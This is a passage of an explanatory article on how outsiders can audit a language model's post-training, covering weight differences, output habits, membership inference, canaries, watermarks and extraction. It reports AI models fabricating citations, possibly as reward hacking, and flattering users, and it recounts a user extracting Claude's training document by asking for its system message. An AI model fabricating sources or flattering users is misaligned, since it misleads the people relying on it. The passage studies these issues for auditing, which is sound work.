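| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

A run is outside the spread if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other. SFT runs were clearly outside the spread, and were outside it again on Llama 3.1 8B. But even for SFT, the distance between two reruns was more than half the distance from either one to the base, so much of what an auditor saw in a single comparison could be specific to that run.

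DPO was at the edge of its spread, and more training did not consistently move it outward. The effect of GRPO was too small for the method to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. This doesn't show that GRPO left the network unchanged. The network's accuracy on the training task rose, and the method could miss a change common to all the runs if it was no larger than the distance between them. The GRPO runs were also light by current standards, and differences in their length, and in one case their reward, widened the spread.

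Recomputing the concept pairs on a different type of graphics processor changed them about as much as rerunning with a different seed did. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported that DPO's effect grew with training, with none of the four runs falling outside the spread at 12 steps, two at 29 and all four at 60. They withdrew the claim after finding that the result depended on mixing processor types.

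### What a few reruns can prove

However large the effect, a handful of reruns can't provide strong statistical evidence by this test. Suppose the auditor has $k$ reruns of a recipe and one other model, and assumes for the sake of argument that the other model is simply one more run. There are then $k+1$ models of the same kind. At most one of them can be further from all the others than any of those others are from each other. By symmetry each model is equally likely to be that outlier, so the probability that it happens to be the one under investigation is at most

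$$p=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2. The auditor needs 19 reruns to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. The six distances between four reruns are not independent observations, because they all come from the same four models. Chen and colleagues report that SFT moved the model 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but they treat that number as a measure of size, not a probability. They later made 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside the spread, giving a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

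The assumption of symmetry is hard to justify when the other model is the base, because every run started from it. The assumption is much more reasonable when an auditor is checking a declared recipe. If the developer's statement is true, the released model is one more run of that recipe, apart from differences in hardware and software that the auditor would have to control. The auditor can rerun the recipe 19 times and check whether the released model is the outlier.

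The test would then be practical only for stages that take little compute to rerun. Rerunning InstructGPT's SFT stage 19 times would take less than 3% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, but rerunning its PPO stage 19 times would take nearly a third.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Chen and colleagues made four SFT and four DPO runs of 29 steps, and every SFT run was further from the base than every DPO run. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, all equally likely if the recipes made no difference. Only two of them separate the groups completely, one with SFT further away and one with DPO further away, so the probability of complete separation would be $2/70$, or about 0.029. Three runs of each would give $2/20$, or 0.1, so with equal groups, four runs of each is the fewest that can get below 0.05.

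That result shows a difference between two training recipes, but the algorithms may not have caused it. DPO again had a learning rate one-tenth of SFT's, and the runs also differed in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

### Matched settings and missing checkpoints

The distinction most likely to remain detectable under matched settings is between training on a fixed dataset and training on text the model has just written. Mukherjee and colleagues' sparse SFT models and Nikolich and colleagues' two versions of GRPO both suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the loss function. The settings weren't fully matched, however, since online GRPO ran for 600 steps and the offline methods for 1,000. An auditor also couldn't use this distinction to tell online GRPO from repeated rounds of rejection sampling and SFT, because the model writes its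 own answers in both.

The evidence for telling SFT from DPO is harder to judge. The two differ clearly in both direct comparisons, but their learning rates also differ tenfold in both, which could account for the result. The difference would probably be recognizable if a developer used conventional settings, but might not be if the settings were unusual. Telling SFT on all answers from SFT on filtered answers, or GRPO from its close variants, looks much less feasible with any of these measures.

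One stage of training can hide another. Klear-Reasoner-8B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues measured, went through SFT and then GRPO. SFT left only 0.6% of the base model's weights unchanged, and GRPO then left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged. An auditor who compared the finished model directly with the base would find hardly any unchanged weights and see no sign of GRPO. To detect GRPO with this test, the auditor would need the checkpoint between the two stages. A final round of ordinary SFT could hide earlier reinforcement learning in the same way.

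One run of each stage may not be enough, even with every intermediate checkpoint. Chen and colleagues examined Tülu 3, an open series of models with one released checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO, and two alternative versions after reinforcement learning. Most of the change occurred during SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the model no more than the two alternative versions differed from each other. With only two runs, the rank test can't give a probability below one third.

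An auditor with only the final weights can't calculate a weight difference, and patterns in a single checkpoint can be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO models, 1% of the active later-layer concepts accounted for a large share of the connections between layers. The base model had nearly the same concentration before that training, with 42.7% of the total in the top 1%, but an auditor who saw only the final checkpoint could easily mistake the pattern for an effect of reinforcement learning.

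These studies mostly describe differences between recipes that the researchers already knew. Identifying an unknown recipe is harder. A good test would train a classifier on weight differences from several model families, with a range of learning rates, run lengths and data sources for each algorithm, and then test whether it can identify the algorithm used on families excluded from training. Without that variation, the classifier could score well just by detecting the learning rate each algorithm usually uses.

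## Do habits in a model's output reveal preference optimization?

An auditor who can't get an earlier checkpoint can still query the finished model and look for habits that researchers associate with preference optimization, such as repetitive answers or flattery. A well-known 2022 attempt to infer the training method this way reached the wrong conclusion.

### The case of text-davinci-002

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the model kept replying that the question had no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. Asked to pick a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly. If janus rewrote part of an answer, the model usually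 returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. With more random sampling, the text turned to nonsense before it became varied.

Janus called this narrowing *mode collapse* and at first attributed it to RLHF, which credible sources later said OpenAI hadn't used on this model. The attribution had seemed reasonable because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever scores well, and OpenAI had presented its InstructGPT models as products of RLHF. However, a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method" with the same human feedback data. According to a later correction in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months before hearing from those sources. OpenAI's index of its models then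 gave the method as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

Human judgments had therefore shaped the model, as janus supposed, but they were used to select examples for SFT rather than to train a reward model. Janus had good reasons to expect collapse under RLHF but no measurement of how often it happens under SFT on selected outputs. The likelihood ratio depends on how often collapse happens under each method.

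A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and did not find the preference for 97. On four prompts for random numbers, no model consistently had the highest entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and highest when it spreads probability evenly. Readers also pointed out that text-davinci-002 was built on a model called code-davinci-002, so davinci was the wrong predecessor to compare it with.

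The follow-up left the question open. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more similar to one another than text-davinci-002's and suggested that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A model might vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

### Narrower answers

In theory, preference optimization should make answers less varied. The RLHF optimum scales each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equal probability, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.20. Before training, two independent samples differ half the time. At the optimum, they differ 21% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 3.5% of the time with $\beta=0.05$.

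*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy fell continuously during RLHF, and *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found lower diversity after RLHF in most of its tests.

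But SFT can have the same effect, and in one open model family its effect was larger. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

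| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same types of training, but DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data used before DPO. Think's SFT examples came from two other models, so its answers were already much alike and DPO had little diversity left to remove. Think and Instruct ended up almost equally diverse, so an auditor who saw only the finished models couldn't tell how much of the loss DPO had caused.

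Prolonged SFT can narrow a model's outputs even without a second model to learn from. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints that had received different amounts of SFT and no reinforcement learning. Token entropy was 0.281 after light SFT, 0.184 after moderate SFT and 0.024 after excessive SFT. Low entropy in a finished model could therefore result from excessive SFT alone.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. On a creative writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model told more similar stories in more varied language, much as the commenter on text-davinci-003 had suspected. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that SFT and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions and the diversity of whole outputs in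 different ways.

A model's answers may also become less varied because fewer of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. An auditor looking for signs of preference optimization should therefore prefer tasks with many good answers.

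The diversity of a model's outputs may reveal a little about the grader used in training. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. This is weak evidence, from only six such models, that strict pass/fail rewards narrow outputs more, and it isn't enough to identify a grader.

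### Misplaced confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pre-training encourages calibration because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Preference optimization does not reward this match. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives an answer a 70% probability, and a reward model scores that answer 0.20 above the only alternative. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives the answer a probability of about 95%, although it is still right 70% of the time.

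The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says that pre-trained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may remove this property. The follow-up post on mode collapse notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows the same loss of calibration. But comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which stage was responsible, because SFT usually comes before RLHF.

SFT can also cause overconfidence. If the training data contains only one answer to each question, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, even if the answer is doubtful. Text-davinci-002 was poorly calibrated even though it wasn't trained with RLHF. When janus asked it to report the roll of a fair die, it strongly favored the highest number. Poor calibration is therefore good evidence that a developer post-trained the model, but weak evidence that they used preference optimization.

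### Length, favorite words and citations

Labelers who can't check every claim may favor answers that look thorough. If they slightly prefer longer answers, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and training will then make the model more long-winded. Training can make a word more common in the same way. Suppose a word appears in 1% of a model's answers, and the reward model scores those answers 0.10 higher than otherwise similar ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the word appears in about 2.7% of answers at the optimum. But SFT on examples in which 2.7% of answers contain the word could produce the same result. To interpret long answers or a favorite word, an auditor would need to know how long the SFT examples were and which words they used.

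*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how a habit of this kind, citing sources, can build up over several stages. Naboulsi asked each checkpoint of three open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, each in four versions, one of which asked for citations. The table gives the share of answers that cited at least one source, averaged over the four versions.

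| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

In every model, SFT caused the largest increase and DPO added another 17 to 21 points. That consistency suggests that preference optimization can strengthen this habit, although the two Tülu models share a recipe and so aren't independent tests. An auditor with the SFT checkpoint could measure DPO's contribution directly, but an auditor with only the final model would see a figure of around 80% and couldn't tell how much each stage added.

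Longer answers don't seem to explain much of the habit of citing sources. When the questions asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources, the share of answers with citations rose only from 67.7% to 70.2%, averaged over all the checkpoints.

Many of the citations were fake. When the question asked for sources, the estimated chance that a post-trained model's answer contained a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74%. For base models, which rarely cited anything, it fell from 9% to under 1%. Fabrication rose steeply at SFT and then leveled off, so this difference between base and post-trained models doesn't point to preference optimization in particular.

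Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher 86% of the time, mainly because that answer had more citations. A judge that doesn't check sources would therefore reward the habit, but this doesn't show that such a judge created it. Naboulsi concludes that flawed rewards may cause fake citations, but that ordinary instruction-following could also explain them, and only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

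### Flattery and default opinions

Sycophancy has a similar explanation, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT supports this, because it links the model's flattery to a reward based on users' ratings. But OpenAI knew which rewards it had changed, which an outside auditor wouldn't know. The final Tülu-3 70B model gave way most under pressure on largely the same test items as its DPO checkpoint. This suggests that much of the pattern was in place before the final reinforcement learning stage, but it doesn't show whether DPO or SFT created it.

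Preference optimization might also make a model settle on one opinion. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The two answers to each question reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained models to favor one side, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

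All three methods made the trained side the model's default. The preference carried over to topics the researchers had left out of training and to answers the models wrote in their own words. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions early in the first pass through the data. They also became harder to steer, and with enough training they chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite point of view.

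Since SFT, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, a fixed opinion is weak evidence for any one of them. How strongly a model favors an opinion compared with its training data may be more specific evidence. A model trained with SFT on examples that favor A 55% of the time tends toward favoring A at the same rate, whereas DPO with $\beta=0.1$ can turn a judge's 55% preference into 88%, as in the earlier two-answer example. An auditor who knew the mix of opinions in the data could therefore treat a much more one-sided model as evidence of preference optimization. But DPO with $\beta=1$ would also stop at 55%, so a model that matched its data wouldn't rule DPO out. The experiments by Dierking and colleagues don't test this, because their SFT examples always favored the same side and only some of their RLHF runs included disagreement.

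### Habits copied from another model

The most serious problem for all these signatures is that one model can learn them from another. Developers often use SFT on answers written by an existing model, known as the *teacher*. If the teacher has learned a habit through preference optimization, its answers contain the habit and the new model can learn it without any preference training of its own. For a teacher $\pi_T$, the SFT loss on one prompt is

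$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=H(\pi_T)+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_T(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $H(\pi_T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's answers. Training can't change that term, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero and the new model gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. A perfect copy would have the teacher's typical length, favorite words, opinions and misplaced confidence, and no test of its outputs could tell the two apart. Real copies are imperfect, because the developer has a limited number of examples and often mixes several teachers.

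For illustration, suppose that 90% of preference-tuned models have a certain habit, and so do 40% of models fine-tuned on their outputs. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so an auditor who began at even odds would be only 69% confident in preference optimization after seeing the habit. If the only alternative were SFT on human writing, and 5% of those models had the habit, the same observation would raise the auditor's confidence to 95%. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on where the SFT examples came from, which is often what the auditor doesn't know. (Whether an auditor can identify the teacher is a separate question.)

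Copying is common. Think's two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Instruct's SFT data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. All five of those models had been post-trained.

Copying may even explain the collapse in text-davinci-002. Janus suggested that the highly rated outputs in the model's training data came from RLHF models, so SFT passed on a habit that RLHF had created. The follow-up post objects that text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, doesn't share the preference for 97. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 later, so its behavior is poor evidence about the earlier models that produced those outputs. Without the training examples or the models that produced them, an outsider can't tell whether the collapse began with RLHF.

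### Habits that later training removes

If developers left habits alone, the absence of a habit would be more informative than its presence. In the same illustration, 10% of preference-tuned models lack the habit, compared with 60% of the copies, so its absence would lower the auditor's confidence in preference optimization from 50% to 14%. But developers can change a habit during preference training or afterward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to the usual reward. The resulting models used more varied wording than the SFT models in the comparison, the opposite of what an auditor would expect after RLHF.

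More SFT can also undo some of the narrowing. OLMo 3 Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and further SFT on a broader mix of examples restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. An auditor who saw only Instruct's SFT checkpoint would underestimate how much the earlier training had narrowed the model.

Later training may remove one effect and leave another. Dierking and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability to answer from the opposing point of view and briefly trained them to recognize which answer matched which value. The models could then take either side when instructed on more than 90% of test questions, but by default they still largely gave the opinion they had learned. An auditor who tested only whether the model could argue both sides would find little sign of the one-sided training, which would still show in its answers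 to neutral questions.

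## Can an auditor show that particular training data was used?

An auditor who knew which texts a developer trained on could resolve many of the ambiguities about where a model's habits came from, such as whether its long answers came from long SFT examples. A newspaper or data vendor may only want to know whether the developer used its texts without permission. Answering either question requires *membership inference*, a test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. Researchers call the examples in the data *members* and all others *non-members*.

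### Scoring an example

Training on a text usually makes a model more likely to produce it, but some texts are likely under any model. The auditor therefore compares the model with a reference model that hasn't trained on the text, ideally the checkpoint from just before the stage being audited. The score is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, and the auditor classifies the example as training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a stock phrase has a log-probability of −5 under the model and −6 under the reference, while an unusual paragraph has −40 and −52. The paragraph scores 12 and the phrase only 1, even though the phrase is far more probable.

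The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC is a poor guide to how much to trust an accusation, because it averages over thresholds that flag far too many non-members. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is more useful. Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate examples are members. A test that catches half the members and flags 10% of non-members has a ratio of 5, and it flags 50 members along with 990 non-members. A stricter test that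 catches 8% of members and flags 0.1% of non-members has a ratio of 80. It flags 8 members and about 10 non-members, so each flag is a serious lead, though not proof.

### Preference pairs

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for preference data called PREMIA. For a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it computes

$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

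If training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the score is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. If training changed neither, the score is 0.

The researchers trained several open models with DPO and with PPO on two datasets. One contains answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with the higher-voted answer preferred. The other contains film reviews based on IMDB, with the more positive text preferred. The table gives the AUC for whole pairs, with the SFT model as the reference.

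| Model | Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | Stack Exchange | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | IMDB | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |

DPO leaks more because its loss acts directly on the two answers in the pair. Training widens almost the same gap that PREMIA measures, but DPO uses the logarithms of the two ratios. With PPO, the pair is used only to train the reward model, and the language model may never be trained on either answer. An auditor who suspects that PPO was used might get better results by testing the reward model, if the developer will provide it.

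Training settings may explain some of the gap, as with weight differences. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate more than nine times as high for DPO as for PPO, and larger updates probably leave a stronger trace of each pair.

The weak IMDB results suggest that individual training pairs are hard to identify when the preference they teach is simple. Mistral 7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of the first epoch. Once a model has learned to prefer positive reviews, it treats unseen pairs much like the ones it trained on.

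The exact predecessor isn't essential for this test. With a 3-billion-parameter sibling as the reference, the AUC for Open-LLaMA 7B on Stack Exchange fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. However, the results are all AUCs, so they don't show how many pairs an auditor could identify at a very low false-positive rate.

### Prompts used in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the auditor has no fixed answer to score. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* therefore uses a method called DIBA, which compares the model's behavior on a prompt before and after training. The auditor samples several answers from each checkpoint, then measures how much the success rate changed and how far the token probabilities moved. A classifier combines these measurements to predict whether the prompt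 was in the training data. In the main tests, the classifier learned from other prompts whose use in training was already known, drawn from the same collection of competition mathematics.

| Training | AUC | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, GRPO | 0.713 | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, DAPO | 0.835 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 0.749 | 8.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DAPO | 0.819 | 10.7% |

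The older tests, which use the likelihood of fixed or sampled answers, all had AUCs of 0.65 or less and caught at most 1.6% of members. AUC can be misleading, however. Of the individual measurements that make up DIBA, the trained model's success rate had the highest AUC, but for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model it caught almost no members at the strict threshold.

Even the strict figures need some caution, because the study's breakdown by type of prompt covers only 508 prompts. A single false positive among them would put the rate above 0.1%, and finding none is compatible with a true rate several times higher than that.

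DIBA worked best on prompts where the model was still improving, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.94. On prompts that both checkpoints always solved, the AUC was near chance, between 0.49 and 0.55. This fits how GRPO works, since the reward has no effect when all the answers in a group score the same. An auditor therefore can't expect to detect a training prompt that the model learned nothing from. DIBA also needed heavy training, because it did little better than chance early in the runs, and the full runs made 60 passes through the data.

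Most of the false positives were easy prompts. The earlier checkpoint already handled them well, and training on other problems improved the model's answers further. So a model that has learned a general skill can appear to have trained on any problem that requires it.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only token probabilities from the finished model. The auditor has the model answer a problem by always choosing the most probable token, then shows it that answer and asks for a different approach. The auditor records the entropy at each token of both answers. If the two sequences are very similar, the model is probably stuck on one line of reasoning, which suggests it was rewarded for that reasoning in training.

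The average AUC across four sets of problems was 0.70 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math 7B, while existing tests averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. These estimates are rough because two of the four sets had only 15 members and 15 non-members. An AUC of 0.72 on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.90. A set with 15 non-members also can't measure any false-positive rate between zero and 6.7%.

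Tao and colleagues also tested models trained on preference data. The AUC was 0.62 for both PPO and DPO, so PPO does not always leave less trace than DPO. The size of the difference may depend on the test as well as the training.

Exposure to an example during pre-training can obscure whether it was also used in post-training, so an auditor has to consider both stages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test had an AUC of 0.59. The AUC rose to 0.88 when the researchers kept only the tenth of the problems that seemed least likely to have been in the pre-training data.

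*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can change a model's behavior on its training problems without making them easier to detect from likelihoods. The paper also tested whether real post-training data could be detected in Tülu 3, where a linear classifier on the model's activations had an AUC of at most about 0.55 on one part of the data and 0.61 on another. These low figures are probably closer to what an auditor would face, because the examples came from a released model's actual training mix. In the other studies, researchers trained smaller models for the purpose and knew where to look.

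### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object to using any such test as proof, however good its scores. To accuse a developer of training on a text $x$, the auditor has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't. If $D$ is the training data, $T$ the score and $S$ the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the false-positive rate is

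$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

To estimate the test's false positive rate for $x$, the auditor would have to train many models on all the training data except $x$ and count how often the test still flags $x$. An outsider doesn't know what the rest of the data was and couldn't afford to retrain a large model many times.

Auditors can instead run the test on texts that the developer can't have used, such as articles published after the training data was collected. But this measures how one model treats many texts, while the formula concerns the way many models would treat one text. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half of all models trained without $x$ give it a low loss, and every other text outside the training data has a high loss. An auditor who flags low losses would find no false positives among the other texts, but would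 wrongly accuse half of the developers who never used $x$.

Newer texts may also differ from older ones in topic and style. A model may predict an article from 2022 better than one from 2024 because its training data covered the events of 2022. This problem arises in some recent tests of reinforcement learning data. *LaRA* (2026), which uses a model's internal representations to detect members, compares problems from each model's training set with problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, so a detector could partly succeed by recognizing differences between the two sources. Dai and colleagues sensibly check how well a classifier can separate members from non-members by wording alone, without access to the model.

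Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but limits the test to a narrow period. The developer may also have collected that source years before the cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members would be in the training data.

An auditor could also compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but a model may assign the published version a higher probability without having trained on it, because it may have trained on other texts that the published version influenced. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him.

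Close variants of training texts cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a model trained on a close copy of $x$ should count as one trained without $x$. Training on a paraphrase or lightly edited copy can raise the probability of the original, so the test is likely to flag texts that the developer never used. The risk is probably greater in post-training, where one teacher model may write thousands of similar answers.

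The argument about retraining is weaker for post-training, because some stages take little compute to repeat. An auditor with the rest of the data and the training settings could train many models without the disputed example and check whether the developer's model scores higher on that example than all the retrained models. But a developer that cooperates this much could more simply commit to its dataset in advance.

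Zhang and colleagues also set a standard for proof, but an auditor often needs less. A high score can justify asking the developer for records even if nobody can say exactly how often it would occur by chance.

### Canaries and watermarks

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid the need for retrained models. The owner draws one random string, called a canary, from a large set, publishes it with the data and keeps the rest of the set secret. For example, a news site might put a random identifier in the hidden code of each article, where crawlers would find it but readers wouldn't.

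Suppose the owner creates 1,000 such strings and plants one of them. After the developer releases its model, the owner ranks all 1,000 by how probable the model finds them, and the planted one comes first. If the developer never used the data, the model can't depend on which string the owner drew. Whatever the model's quirks, only one of the 1,000 strings can rank first, and the probability that the owner happened to draw it is

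$$p=\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

More generally, if the set is $\mathcal{X}$ and the auditor accuses the developer whenever the canary is among the top $k$, the false-positive rate is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This bound holds even if the auditor knows nothing about the developer's data or training process.

The guarantee depends on the draw being random and on the canary not influencing anything else the developer might train on. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to compute the ranking, because trying 20 different scores and reporting the best one can raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to up to 2%.

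A canary's failure to rank first is much weaker evidence that the data wasn't used than a first place is that it was. Suppose a canary ranks first 40% of the time when a developer uses data containing it. If the auditor starts at even odds, a first place raises their confidence that the developer used the data to 99.75%, while any other result lowers it only to about 38%. The canary might not rank first even if the developer used the data, because the developer might have removed the string during cleaning or the model might have seen it too few times.

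How well a canary works also depends on the type of post-training. In SFT, the canary can be part of an example answer, and in DPO it can be part of a preferred answer, so training makes it more probable. In GRPO, the model is trained on its own answers, not on the prompt, so a random string hidden in a prompt might leave little trace. The auditor would probably have to plant an unusual problem instead and look for a change in behavior.

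A watermark spreads the random choice across a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then writes the text with a model that slightly favors the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same bias. If half the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should write about 100 green tokens in a sample of 200. Assuming the tokens are independent, fewer than one in 50,000 such samples would contain 130 or more. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark.

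Both methods help only with data that carried a canary or watermark when it was released, so they suit people who produce new data for post-training, such as a firm that sells human preference labels.

### Extraction and Claude's character document

If nobody marked the data, the strongest evidence is to have the model reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts the auditor tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible outputs. If the plausible outputs are about equally likely, then

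$$\mathrm{FPR}\lesssim\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 prompts and one of them produces a 50-token passage from the disputed text. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would be $2^{50}$ possible passages, or about $10^{15}$, and the chance that any of the prompts produced a match by accident would be about one in 100 billion. This reasoning requires a passage that is long and hard to predict. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence about a model's training data, and neither is repeating text from the prompt.

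The best-known extraction of post-training data happened in late 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Gizmodo reports that Richard Weiss asked the model for its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* says the model produced fragments that looked invented, from a document called a soul overview. Weiss eventually recovered a text of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025).

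Weiss at first suspected that the model had made the document up. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, then confirmed that it was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it" (quoted in Futurism). She said this training included supervised learning. Anthropic published a full constitution in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens.

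The formula for extraction doesn't quite apply here, because it requires the auditor to have the text already, and Weiss had no original to compare with. Getting the same words repeatedly would have been some evidence of a source document, but post-trained models can also give nearly identical answers without one. Askell's confirmation settled the matter, though her words "based on" allow for errors in the recovered text. The constitution that Anthropic later published is more than twice as long, so it can't serve as a word-for-word check.

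An auditor also has to rule out that the model was only copying the text from its system message. Willison reports that the document wasn't part of Claude's system message. An auditor with the weights could check this directly by running the model without a system message.

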